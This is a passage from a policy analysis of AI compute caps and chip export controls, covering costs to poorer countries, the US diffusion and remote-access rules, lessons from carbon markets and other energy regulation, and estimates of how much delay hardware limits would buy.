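Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that limits on computing could also help small firms if they came with tradable allowances. They would give each company a free allowance for running AI models, based on how much it produces and on an efficiency standard. A company that used less could sell the rest. They cite DeepSeek, which responded to export controls by building more efficient models, but DeepSeek had thousands of chips, so it is a poor comparison for a start-up. Their scheme pays small firms only if they are more efficient than the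 standard, and large labs can afford specialised chips and engineers to beat it. They also describe a simpler method that some governments use for carbon emissions, in which each company's allowance is a share of its past use, so a new firm would get none.

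## Trace the cost to poorer countries

Most poorer countries are like a small firm that buys AI services and owns no chips, so a limit on chips would mainly raise the price they pay for those services. A few middle-income countries also host data centres for foreign customers, and two recent US rules show what hosts can lose when another government changes the terms.

### Where the computers are

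The World Bank compared countries' computing in its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*.

| Income group | Share of co-location data-centre capacity, June 2025 | Share of US cloud-computing exports, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 84% |
| Upper-middle, including China | 18% | 14% |
| Lower-middle | 5% | 2% |
| Low | Under 0.1% | About 0% |

The first column covers only co-location centres, which rent space and power to other companies, so it leaves out the centres that Google and others build for themselves. Middle-income countries other than China and India have 48% of the world's population but 1% of the capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers.

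AI computing is even more concentrated, and the United States alone has about three quarters of it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), cites Oxford research that found AI data centres in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the centres that other organisations use for AI work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* predicts that countries outside the US, China and Europe will together hold around 11% of AI compute by the end of the decade. Several of the largest projects it counts in that group are in rich countries such as the United Arab Emirates and South Korea.

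Users in poorer countries don't need chips nearby for most purposes. A shop in Lagos can use a model running in Virginia and wait a fraction of a second longer for the answer. The World Bank calls compute highly tradable for this reason, and warns that a local data centre pays off only where power is affordable and reliable and there are plenty of local customers.

### What higher prices would do

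A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is nearly 10% of income for someone who earns $2,500 and 0.3% for someone who earns $85,000. In the earlier example, a production cap at 70% of current sales raised an AI developer's costs by about 25%. If the developer passed on the full increase, the subscription would cost about $60 more a year, or about 2.4% of the poorer person's income.

Few people on $2,500 a year pay for such a subscription, so how soon the service becomes cheap probably matters more to them. The quality-adjusted price of AI services has been falling about 70% a year. At that rate, a service that costs $20 today would cost $2 in just under two years.

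| Measure | Months until a $20 service costs $2 | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | None |
| Production cap, in its first year | 25 | 2 months |
| The same cap a year later, after demand has grown | 29 | 6 months |
| Freeze on hardware progress | 33 | 10 months |

*The table assumes that sellers pass on the whole cost increase and that software keeps improving at the same speed. The second assumption is doubtful under a freeze.*

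These delays are much longer than those most low-income countries would face if they lost the right to import AI chips, since they import hardly any. A cap on AI companies' own research would shorten the delays at first.

### When buying from abroad doesn't work

Some governments require hospitals, banks or ministries to keep records inside the country. These institutions can't send their data to a model hosted abroad, but they can run an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to use, on local machines. One of the largest, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in China in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Even compressed to four bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips. That is over the MIRI treaty's limits on both chips and memory, so a ministry would need a monitored facility to run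 Kimi K3 itself. Smaller models would fit easily within the limits.

People who write in less common languages already pay more to use AI. AI companies charge by the token, and Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found that the same text can need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another (*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, 2023). Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but a 25% price rise would still add more to these users' cost per page than to other users'.

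Adapting a model to a local language takes little computing. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 4% of the lowest threshold in the MIRI treaty. The training run would cost about $275 in rented H100 time at full speed and perhaps $1,000 in practice. Collecting the text would cost far more. The treaty would be a real obstacle for local researchers who want to build a large model from scratch, but few of them could afford to do that now.

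A government can also cut off a service entirely. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Customers in allied countries had no warning and no remedy in their contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe the episode in *Sovereign by necessity?* and recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, share regional computing, and keep the ability to run open-weight models.

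### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a rule on AI chip sales worldwide. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), put countries into three tiers. The US and 18 allies could buy freely, while countries under US arms embargoes, including China, could buy almost nothing. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Kenya, faced caps. BIS called the controls necessary for national security and added exceptions meant to let buyers who raised no concerns keep getting chips.

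| Buyer in the middle tier | Limit in H100s |
|---|---|
| One small buyer, per year, with no licence | 1,700 |
| A whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| A country that signed a security agreement with the US | 100,000 |
| A company approved as a secure buyer, by the end of 2027 | 320,000 |

Orders worth up to about $53 million fell under the small-buyer exemption and didn't count towards the country's cap, so the rule would not have affected a university in Ghana. The countries that stood to lose were those hoping to host very large data centres. Developers in India, for example, have announced sites of one to three gigawatts. At the power use assumed earlier, one gigawatt would run about 730,000 H100s, nearly 15 times the national cap.

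The cap was the same for every country, regardless of population. It would have allowed India one H100 for every 29,000 people and Estonia one for every 27. Approved American cloud companies could exceed it and place up to 7% of their computing in any one middle-tier country. India could therefore have had large data centres as long as American companies owned them.

After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed on the books until November 2026, but nobody had to follow it, so there is no way to measure what it would have cost. It also relied on Washington's ability to set conditions on the rest of the world's computing, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* lists among five assumptions in US AI policy that could prove wrong.

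### The rule of November 2026

The replacement rule (RIN 0694-AK50) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is narrower than the diffusion rule but much harder on the countries it names. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in other countries. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

The first part applies everywhere. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing to companies based in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The licence covers the chips, so renting out computing time doesn't itself count as an export. The obligation continues after the sale, so a centre that later takes on Chinese customers can fall under it. Centres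 that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

"Significant" means a total processing score above 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Those would cost about $23 million and use about one megawatt. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of 23,500 megawatts, an average of about 200 each. The threshold therefore seems to cover almost any AI data centre, as Garcia Herrero (2026) says in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*.

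The second part requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the US government thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass chips on. US-based companies are exempt if suppliers file regular reports. The rule also brings back older licence requirements for several dozen countries, many in the Middle East and Central Asia.

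The list of five changed shortly before publication. An earlier version also included Norway and South Africa (황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

Singapore is rich and the other four are upper-middle-income countries. The rule names no low-income country, probably because none has enough data centres to attract Chinese tenants.

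### Who pays in South-East Asia

Malaysia has the most at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion), or 35.2%, of the investment the government approved in the first nine months of 2026.

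Much of this depends on Chinese customers. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of South-East Asian capacity at 32% to 63%. The Singapore company DayOne, which runs large data centres in Johor, Malaysia, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance. In October it raised about $3.7 billion more to expand there. If the customer leaves, DayOne still owes the money, so its lenders bear part of the risk. Garcia Herrero expects financiers and Chinese AI companies to be the main losers.

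Estimates of cancelled projects are still poor. A Shanghai-based manager who used to run a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". This is one person's guess and probably includes projects that were never going to be built. The manager also said operators reserve large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, even though they may have to pay a penalty later. Developers in Ohio did something similar until they had to pay for what they reserved.

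If half of the RM123.5 billion disappears, and two thirds of that half would have paid for imported chips and other equipment, Malaysian builders, suppliers and workers would lose the remaining third, about RM21 billion ($5 billion) of business. One project manager who left a China-linked firm in Johor in October told Mustaffa he might now have to change industries.

Sellers have gone further than the law requires, as they did after the earlier blacklistings of Chinese firms. Nvidia told its partners in the region that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). A Malaysian data centre with no Chinese tenants may also have to wait for chips.

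Governments in the region have mostly cooperated with Washington. On 24 November the US blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, and six related firms. Malaysia's trade ministry then had data-centre operators told not to serve any of the seven, and said it would not let the country become a route around export controls. DayOne cut ties with Speedmatrix, one of the Malaysian firms on the list, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Host countries may face further restrictions, as US lawmakers want to add more controls to the annual defence bill, according to Wen's *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (2026).

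Some Malaysians would gain, because fewer data centres would mean less pressure on the grid and on household bills. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to use about 40% of Johor's electricity by 2035 (Hsiao, 2026, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*). American cloud companies would also gain, because they can still import chips freely and may be able to take over sites that Chinese tenants leave.

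### What restricted access does to incomes

In *The Global Impact of AI*, the IMF economists Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) modeled the world economy, with each country's gain from AI depending on how much of its work AI can affect, how well prepared it is to adopt AI, and its access to data and technology. They found that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

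They did not model a limit on chips, but the delays worked out above allow a rough estimate. Suppose AI would raise a poor country's output by 3% over ten years, at a steady pace. A freeze that put the country ten months behind would leave its output about 0.25% lower. For Africa as a whole, that is about $7 billion a year. Losing access to AI altogether would leave the country's output 3% lower by the tenth year, about twelve times the loss from paying more and falling ten months behind.

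The 3% is an assumption, and some forecasters would find it far too low. The AI Futures Project expects AI to transform the economy so much that world output might double every year even with a slowdown, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If incomes doubled every year, a country ten months behind would be about 43% poorer than it would otherwise have been, though still far richer than it is today.

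### The EU's carbon border charge

The European Union has already imposed a cost on poorer countries for the sake of a global goal. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have had to pay for the carbon emitted in making them, at about the price European producers pay. The charge is meant to stop production from moving to places with looser climate rules, and it does not exempt the poorest countries.

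Estimates of the damage differ widely. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, estimated in *A European Union Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2021) that a charge of $44 a tonne would cost developing countries $5.9 billion in income and benefit developed countries by $2.5 billion. The African Climate Foundation and the London School of Economics (2023) put the loss for Africa alone at 0.91% of GDP, or about $25 billion, at €87 a tonne. Doubling the carbon price can't explain the whole difference, so the choice of model evidently matters a great deal. The losses are very uneven. Mozambique, which sells a lot of aluminium to Europe, could lose about 1.6% of its GDP, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, but most African countries sell Europe little of what the charge covers.

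A chip cap would hurt poorer countries as buyers, while the carbon charge hurts them as exporters, but both would move money from poorer countries to richer ones. In the earlier example of a cap at 70 units, buyers lost 35.7 for every 100 units they used to buy, and 30 of that was scarcity rent. Suppose Americans buy 60 of the 100 units, poorer countries other than China buy 5, and the US government auctions all the permits. American buyers lose 21.4 and their treasury collects 30, a net gain of 8.6 for the country. The poorer countries lose 1.8 and collect nothing. At late-2025 spending of about $240 billion a year on AI chips, their loss would be $4.3 billion a year, close to UNCTAD's figure for the carbon charge. The 5 units are a guess, probably too high given how little cloud computing these countries buy.

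The EU's carbon charge has two features that the US chip rules lack. A country that taxes its own producers' carbon can have that amount deducted from the charge, and so keep the revenue. A chip cap would offer something similar only if poorer countries received permits or a compensation fund. The EU also gave more than two years' notice, during which importers only had to report their emissions, while the US rule of November 2026 took effect within days of its release.

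### What Plan A offers other countries

Plan A's supporters present it as a deal that would "diffuse AI broadly". That phrase doesn't specify anyone's share of computing, but the cap is so loose that even a small share would be large by today's standards. One percent of the American limit for 2032 would be 50 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what the world had bought by late 2025. Poorer countries could therefore end up with far more computing than they have now and still have very little compared with the US and China.

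Poorer countries would also have little say. In the scenario, countries ban a training method when a majority, weighted by bargaining power, thinks it unsafe. One critic objected that this leaves the big powers to settle everything by threats. The AI Futures Project replied that its plan would still improve on the status quo and leave more companies in more countries with the most capable AI. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, complains that the plan treats third countries as side issues. The plan would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Mongolia would get the construction work but would also host machines that China might one day want to destroy.

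For poorer countries, the ban on new advanced open-weight models may matter more than the cap. These models are their main protection if a foreign government cuts off a service, as the US did in June 2026. A member of the AI Futures Project said in the same exchange that Plan A would still work without the ban. Dropping it would leave the plan's supporters with somewhat less control but would greatly help countries that can't build such models themselves.

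### What they stand to lose in a catastrophe

About 83% of the world's people live outside high-income countries. If advanced AI caused a disaster that killed people everywhere, most of the dead would be in countries that did almost nothing to build it. A slowdown would protect people in those countries too, and its supporters can fairly say that this protection would cost poorer countries very little.

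Suppose a freeze costs someone 0.25% of their income every year for ten years, and a catastrophe would end 40 years of income. The freeze is worth it to them if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 1,600. This threshold is the same for rich and poor because they lose the same fraction of their income. But if incomes would otherwise double every year, being ten months behind costs 43% of everything the person would ever earn, and by this calculation the freeze would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 43 percentage points to be worth it. The true break-even point is much lower, because a person's tenth million dollars is worth less to them than their first, and their life is worth more than their earnings. Poorer countries also lose more people to diseases that AI might help cure, and a delay could mean that some of those people die before a cure arrives.

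Smaller disasters are a stronger reason for poorer countries to want a slowdown. Woodward and Rogoyski report that AI is quickly making sophisticated hacking cheaper, and that most attacks still rely on old weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. Hospitals and banks with few security staff have more of those weaknesses. Slower progress would give these institutions time to fix them, but only if the limits didn't also deny the institutions the AI tools that find such weaknesses.

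## Choose exemptions, permits and compensation: evidence from energy policy

Two laws that cut chip production by the same 30% can put the cost on quite different people, depending largely on who gets the permits, which chips and buyers each law exempts, and where the money goes. Governments have already made these choices in energy and environmental law, and economists have measured some of the results.

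### Free permits and the price of electricity

The EU opened its carbon market in 2005. Power stations and factories must hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can trade permits. At first governments gave away almost all the permits, about 2.2 billion a year, and power companies got about 60% of them.

A free permit still raises the price of electricity, because a company that uses one can no longer sell it. At €20 a tonne, a coal plant uses about €17 of permits for each megawatt-hour and a gas plant €9.60, and neither will run unless the power price covers that. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector*, compared electricity prices in Germany and the Netherlands during 2005 with the prices of fuel and permits, and concluded that companies passed on 60% to 100% of the permit cost. In their model of four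 countries' power markets, the free permits were worth €5.3 billion to €7.7 billion a year to the power companies.

Some companies would have gained even if they had bought every permit, because nuclear plants emit almost nothing but sell power at a price that coal and gas plants set. In the model, before counting any free permits, the industry's profits rose by €5.9 billion with competitive markets and demand that didn't respond to price. With strongly responsive demand the gain was €1.7 billion, and it became a small loss when large producers used their market power.

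A data leak in April 2006 gave economists a way to check this against investors' views. The data showed that companies in several countries had emitted less than expected, and the permit price fell from €28 to €14 in three days. If carbon costs had been hurting heavy emitters, their shares should have risen. Bushnell, Chong and Mansur (2013), in *Profiting from Regulation*, studied 552 European shares and found that those of carbon-intensive firms fell, especially firms that sold mostly within the EU. Investors evidently expected lower product prices to hurt these firms more than cheaper permits would help them. The paper also cites several simulations in which free permits for less than 20% of emissions would have offset lost profits in many industries.

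The cap still cut EU emissions, which from 2005 to 2020 were 14–16% lower than they would have been without the market, according to Bruegel's *Europe's emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026). Since 2013 most power companies have had to buy their permits, and auctions have raised over €245 billion. Other industries kept most of their free permits. CE Delft's *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS 2008-2019*, a study published by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, estimates that they earned €26 billion to €46 billion by passing on the cost of permits they had received free.

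Free permits have proved hard to take back. The EU planned to end them by 2034 for industries that its carbon border charge protects. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2038, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). From 2031, companies would have to invest the full value of their free permits in cutting emissions, the law firm Linklaters reports. A compromise that leaked in November also included concessions on free permits, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

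### Who gets the 30

In the earlier example, a production cap of 70 units raises the price of computing from 1 to 1.43 and creates a scarcity rent of 30. The European evidence suggests that buyers would pay 1.43 whether chip makers bought their permits or received them free.

| Who gets the permits | Chip makers | Chip buyers | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, free | +30 | −35.7 | 0 |
| Buyers, free, in proportion to past purchases | 0 | −5.7 | 0 |
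| Highest bidders at an auction | 0 | −35.7 | +30 |
| Half free to chip makers, half auctioned | +15 | −35.7 | +15 |

*Chip makers sell at cost before the cap. If they sell at twice their cost, subtract 15 from the first column.*

At late-2025 spending on AI chips, the 30 would be about $72 billion a year. If chips sell for twice what they cost to make, free permits for half of the output would leave chip makers as well off as before. Any free permits beyond that would be a windfall for them.

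Free permits for buyers are less generous than they look in the table, because five companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute. If those companies' past purchases were in proportion, they would receive 21 of the 30, and they could still charge their own customers the higher price, as the power companies did.

An auction that covered only new chips wouldn't capture the whole rent either. In the version of the example with 33 units already installed, it would raise only 16, and the owners of the installed units would collect the other 14, much as Europe's nuclear plants gained from a higher power price. To collect the rest, the government would have to require a yearly permit for running any chip, new or old.

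### The AI Cap-and-Trade model

Bornstein and Bedi model a permit scheme for AI mathematically. A company chooses x, the number of operations it uses to answer its customers. More operations improve the answers, but with diminishing returns, and the shortfall in quality is 1/x^k, where k is a positive constant. Each operation costs the company an amount a, so it does best by choosing x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

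Under the scheme, each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold at price b, so the true cost of an operation is a + b. The best choice falls to x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). If k is 1 and an allowance costs as much as the computing itself, the company cuts its computing by 29%. The formula implies an elasticity of demand of 1/(k+1), which is 0.5 when k is 1 and always below 1, in line with the short-run estimates for cloud machines.

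The formula doesn't include the number of free allowances, so a company does the same amount of computing whether it gets many or few. Only its profit changes, as in the European result.

Bornstein and Bedi's equations give each company a fixed number of allowances, but their proposal ties the number to the company's own recent computing. A company with exactly the standard efficiency would get enough allowances to cover all its recent computing. Computing more this year would earn a company more allowances later, which weakens the reason to cut back. Sijm and colleagues made the same point about power companies that expected their current output to determine their future permits. The equations also take the allowance price as given, so they don't ensure that companies with allowances to sell will find buyers.

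The proposal covers only computing for customers because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all AI computing would harm research. They aim to cut emissions and help small companies. The scheme might backfire as a way to slow AI down, because it makes serving customers more expensive and leaves training alone. A company short of allowances could move its chips to training. Larsen and Dean's cap on capabilities research would push chips in the opposite direction.

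### Cars that gained weight

Japan's fuel-economy targets get easier in steps as a car's weight increases, so adding a few kilograms can move a car into an easier class. Regulators tie targets to weight to go easier on products for which a single standard would be hard to meet. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for cars that weighed just enough to reach the next step. If carmakers had ignored the steps, weights would have been spread out smoothly, so the extra cars at each step show how many had been made heavier. Carmakers had added weight to about 10% of cars, by roughly 110 kilograms on average. The extra weight increases fuel use and makes a car more dangerous to anyone it hits.

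Ito and Sallee also studied how makers redesigned their cars when Japan offered incentives for beating the targets. They estimate that the weight-based rule cost about twice as much as a single standard for all cars would have with credit trading, but less than a single standard without trading.

Chip designers respond to steps in the same way, except that they remove features, as Nvidia did with the H800 and the RTX 4090 D. A permit scheme with a threshold would give them a much stronger reason to remove features. At the 43% price rise in the example, a permit for one H100-equivalent would be worth about $13,300. If every chip with a processing score above 4,800 needed permits, an RTX 4090 would need about $4,450 worth, more than twice its launch price, while the slightly weaker RTX 4090 D would need none.

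A government could remove the step by charging only for the part of the score above 4,800. The RTX 4090 would then need about $410 worth of permits, and designers would gain little by removing a few cores to get under the threshold. But AI companies could avoid the charge by linking many chips that score just under 4,800, so the rule would also need to limit how many of those chips one buyer could hold.

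### Old cars and old chips

US fuel-economy standards apply only to new cars, but they also raise used-car prices, because people keep their cars longer when new ones become more expensive or less appealing. Mark Jacobsen's 2013 paper *Evaluating US Fuel Economy Standards in a Model with Producer and Household Heterogeneity* simulates a stricter standard. When the model includes the used-car market, poorer households lose a larger share of their income than richer ones, because they mostly buy used cars. Almost all of the lost profit falls on American carmakers, which sold more of the large vehicles that the standard penalises.

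The policy also loses some of its effect when owners keep old cars longer. *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (2015), by Jacobsen and Arthur van Benthem, uses swings in petrol prices to estimate how owners respond to changes in used-car values. These swings affect the value of inefficient cars more than efficient ones. When the value of used cars rises by 1%, owners scrap about 0.7% fewer of them. In the paper's simulation, 13–16% of the standard's expected fuel savings are lost because old cars stay on the road.

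Small firms that rent older chips are in a similar position to used-car buyers, and the tripling of A100 prices in China shows how fast the cost can reach them. At first, leakage would be much smaller than with cars. At the pace of growth in 2025, chips more than three years old make up under 4% of the world's AI compute, so keeping all of them running would add little. After a decade under a cap, old chips would be a large part of the stock, and leakage would be closer to that from cars.

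Exempting old chips protects small laboratories that own a few H100s, but it also gives most of the windfall to the five largest owners. A rule could instead exempt each owner's first 16 H100-equivalents, old or new, and require yearly permits for the rest.

### Small refineries

The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires refineries to blend a quota of biofuel into petrol and diesel, or to buy credits from someone who has blended more than required. A refinery that processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for an exemption if the quota causes it "disproportionate economic hardship". The limit applies to the refinery, not its owner, so small plants belonging to large oil companies can apply.

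The EPA granted 7 exemptions for 2015 and 35 for 2017. The 2017 exemptions covered about 1.8 billion gallons of a national quota of 19.3 billion, and the agency didn't make other refineries blend more to compensate. Biofuel producers sued. In 2020 an appeals court ruled that only refineries with an unbroken run of exemptions could extend them, and in 2021 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3. The EPA then rejected every pending request in 2022 and lost again in court. In August 2025 it ruled on 175 requests, granting 63 in full and half the relief sought in another 77.

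In 2022 the agency reasoned that small refineries don't suffer hardship, because every refinery recovers the cost of the credits through higher fuel prices. Knittel, Meiselman and Stock had found in 2017 that wholesale fuel prices rose about one for one with the cost of credits. If that holds for small refineries, an exempt one gets the higher price without paying for credits. Refiners object that they can't charge the higher price in some local markets.

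Exempting small buyers from a chip cap would likewise either raise the price for everyone else or loosen the cap. Suppose small firms buy 10 of the 100 units and keep the right to buy 10 at the old price. If the total stays at 70, everyone else has 60 units instead of 63, and the price they pay rises from 1.43 to 1.50. If the government lets the total grow, the price stays near 1.43 but the cap is looser by about 3 units. Either result may be acceptable, but the law should specify which one applies. It should also count all companies under one owner as a single buyer and restrict resale, or large developers will buy through small firms.

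### Who pays a carbon tax, before and after rebates

In rich countries a carbon tax usually takes a larger share of income from the poor, who spend more of their money on heating and petrol. In 2012 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a tax of $28 a tonne would cost the poorest fifth of households about 2.5% of their after-tax income and the richest fifth less than 1%. The pattern reverses in many poorer countries. Dorband and colleagues (2019) combined household spending surveys from 87 low- and middle-income countries with data on the carbon emitted in making what people buy. Where average income was below about $15,000 a person, a carbon tax would on average take a larger share of income from the rich, because the poorest households there own no car and use little electricity.

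In a rich country, equal payments to everyone can shift the burden from poorer households to richer ones. A household on $20,000 that pays 2.5% of its income loses $500, and one on $250,000 that pays 0.8% loses $2,000. If the government splits the $2,500 equally between them, the poorer household ends up $750 ahead and the richer one $750 behind.

Most of a chip cap's direct cost would presumably fall on richer households, which buy more AI services, though firms would pass some of it on to everyone. If the US government auctioned all the permits in the 100-unit example, an equal dividend would give each American about $210 a year, while more expensive computing would cost them about $150 on average. The dividend would matter far more under Plan A, because only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 in its scenario, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

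Rebates don't necessarily make a policy popular. Canada returned about 90% of its carbon charge on household fuel as flat payments, and its Parliamentary Budget Officer found that most households got back more than they paid directly. The government scrapped the charge in April 2025 anyway.

Governments also tend to spend the money on the industries that complain. Bruegel reports that Germany spent about €2.4 billion in 2023 on energy subsidies for carbon-intensive industries. Under a fixed chip cap, a general subsidy for computing would not help buyers. Only 70 units are for sale, so buyers would bid the price up by the amount of the subsidy, and the permit holders would get the money.

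### How the ozone treaty helped poorer countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person got a ten-year grace period, and most had until 2010 to finish.

The Montreal Protocol allowed exemptions for essential uses of CFCs. A use qualified only if it had no workable substitute and was either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. Governments had to apply for specific quantities, which its members reviewed. Most of the exempted CFCs went into asthma inhalers, and the exemptions ended once manufacturers had switched to other propellants.

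The Multilateral Fund, which rich countries pay into, covers the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It paid China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC factories. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. Donors agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

A similar fund for a chip cap would have to be larger, but permit revenue could easily finance it. In the earlier example, poorer countries other than China lost $4.3 billion a year as buyers, which is about 13 times the Multilateral Fund's yearly budget but only 6% of the permit revenue. Essential-use exemptions would also suit scientific computing better than a blanket exemption, since a weather service could request a specific number of chips for a specific purpose.

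The grace period is harder to copy. The United States has roughly 33 H100-equivalents for every 1,000 people, China fewer than 2 and the rest of the world about a quarter of one. Any per-person limit that exempted India and Nigeria would probably exempt China too, and China became the world's largest CFC producer during its grace period. A chip agreement between the United States and China could not allow that. It could instead exempt countries whose total AI compute is less than, say, 1% of the world's.

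### Where the comparison breaks

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so regulators can price each tonne and let companies trade permits. The danger from AI chips depends on how they are used. A hundred thousand chips spread among hospitals and weather services pose little of the danger that supporters of a slowdown fear, but the same chips in one training run might pose a lot.

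Trading can therefore remove the wrong uses. Suppose AI developers use 30 of the 100 units with an elasticity of 0.5, because they will pay a lot to stay ahead, and everyone else uses 70 with an elasticity of 1.5. A cap at 70 raises the price to about 1.36. Developers cut their use by 14%, to about 26 units, while everyone else cuts by 37%, to about 44. Trading has cut the uses that people value least, as it should in a carbon market, but the risky use, AI development, has fallen only modestly.

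Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a fixed limit is safer than a tax when damage rises steeply past some point, because a tax set slightly too low lets too much through. If the danger comes from a single very large training run, this argument supports a limit on such runs much more than a price on every chip. Supporters of a production cap reply that governments can count chips more easily than they can see what the chips are doing, and that a cap on use fails if companies cheat.

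### A checklist for a chip measure

| Decision | Choice that protects ordinary users | What it costs or risks |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | The largest training runs or research computing | Needs inspection of how companies use their chips |
| Who gets the permits | Auction, with enough free permits to cover chip makers' losses | Chip makers and large buyers will oppose it |
| When free permits end | A date in the law itself | Industry will press to extend it |
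| Where the threshold lies | A charge that rises gradually above a floor | Developers may link many small chips |
| Chips already in use | Yearly permits above a small holding | Owners must register old chips |
| Small buyers | A fixed quantity for each corporate group, with limits on resale | Others pay slightly more, or the cap loosens |
| Science and medicine | Exemptions for named uses and quantities | Delay and paperwork for each application |
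| The revenue | Equal payments to people, not subsidies for computing | Doesn't restore computing to those who lost it |
| Poorer countries | A share of the revenue and a voice in spending it | Voters in rich countries may object |

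## Estimate how much delay the measure buys

Supporters accept the costs of slower hardware because they expect it to give researchers more time to learn how to keep advanced AI safe. How much time it would give them depends on how much of AI progress comes from chips.

### Chips, spending and algorithms

Developers train more capable models each year by using better chips, spending more money and finding training algorithms that reach the same result with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year and the cost of the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold, which together explain the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues divided the fall in the price of openly available models by the fall in hardware prices and estimated that algorithms improve about threefold a year.

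The three rates multiply to 15.6, so a year of progress is equivalent to having nearly 16 times as much compute with unchanged methods. On a logarithmic scale, where growth rates add, better chips contribute about 15% of the total, higher spending 45% and better algorithms 40%.

Suppose a policy halves the pace of hardware progress, so that chips take two years to improve as much as they used to in one. Performance per dollar then grows 22% a year, and the total grows 12.8-fold a year instead of 15.6-fold. After three years, developers have about 55% of the compute they would otherwise have had. At the normal pace of about 26% a month, they would make up that shortfall in less than three months. A complete three-year freeze would leave them with 30% of the compute and about five months behind, and everyone who buys computing would pay 3.3 times as much for it as without the freeze.

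The estimated delay depends on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports three independent estimates of between three- and fourfold a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds only 1.6-fold when the training data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its 60-fold estimate by tracking the cheapest model yet to reach each level of ability, so it includes whatever latecomers learn from the leaders. The three-year freeze puts developers seven months behind if progress is 1.6-fold a year, and two and a half months behind if it is 60-fold.

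### Do better algorithms need more chips?

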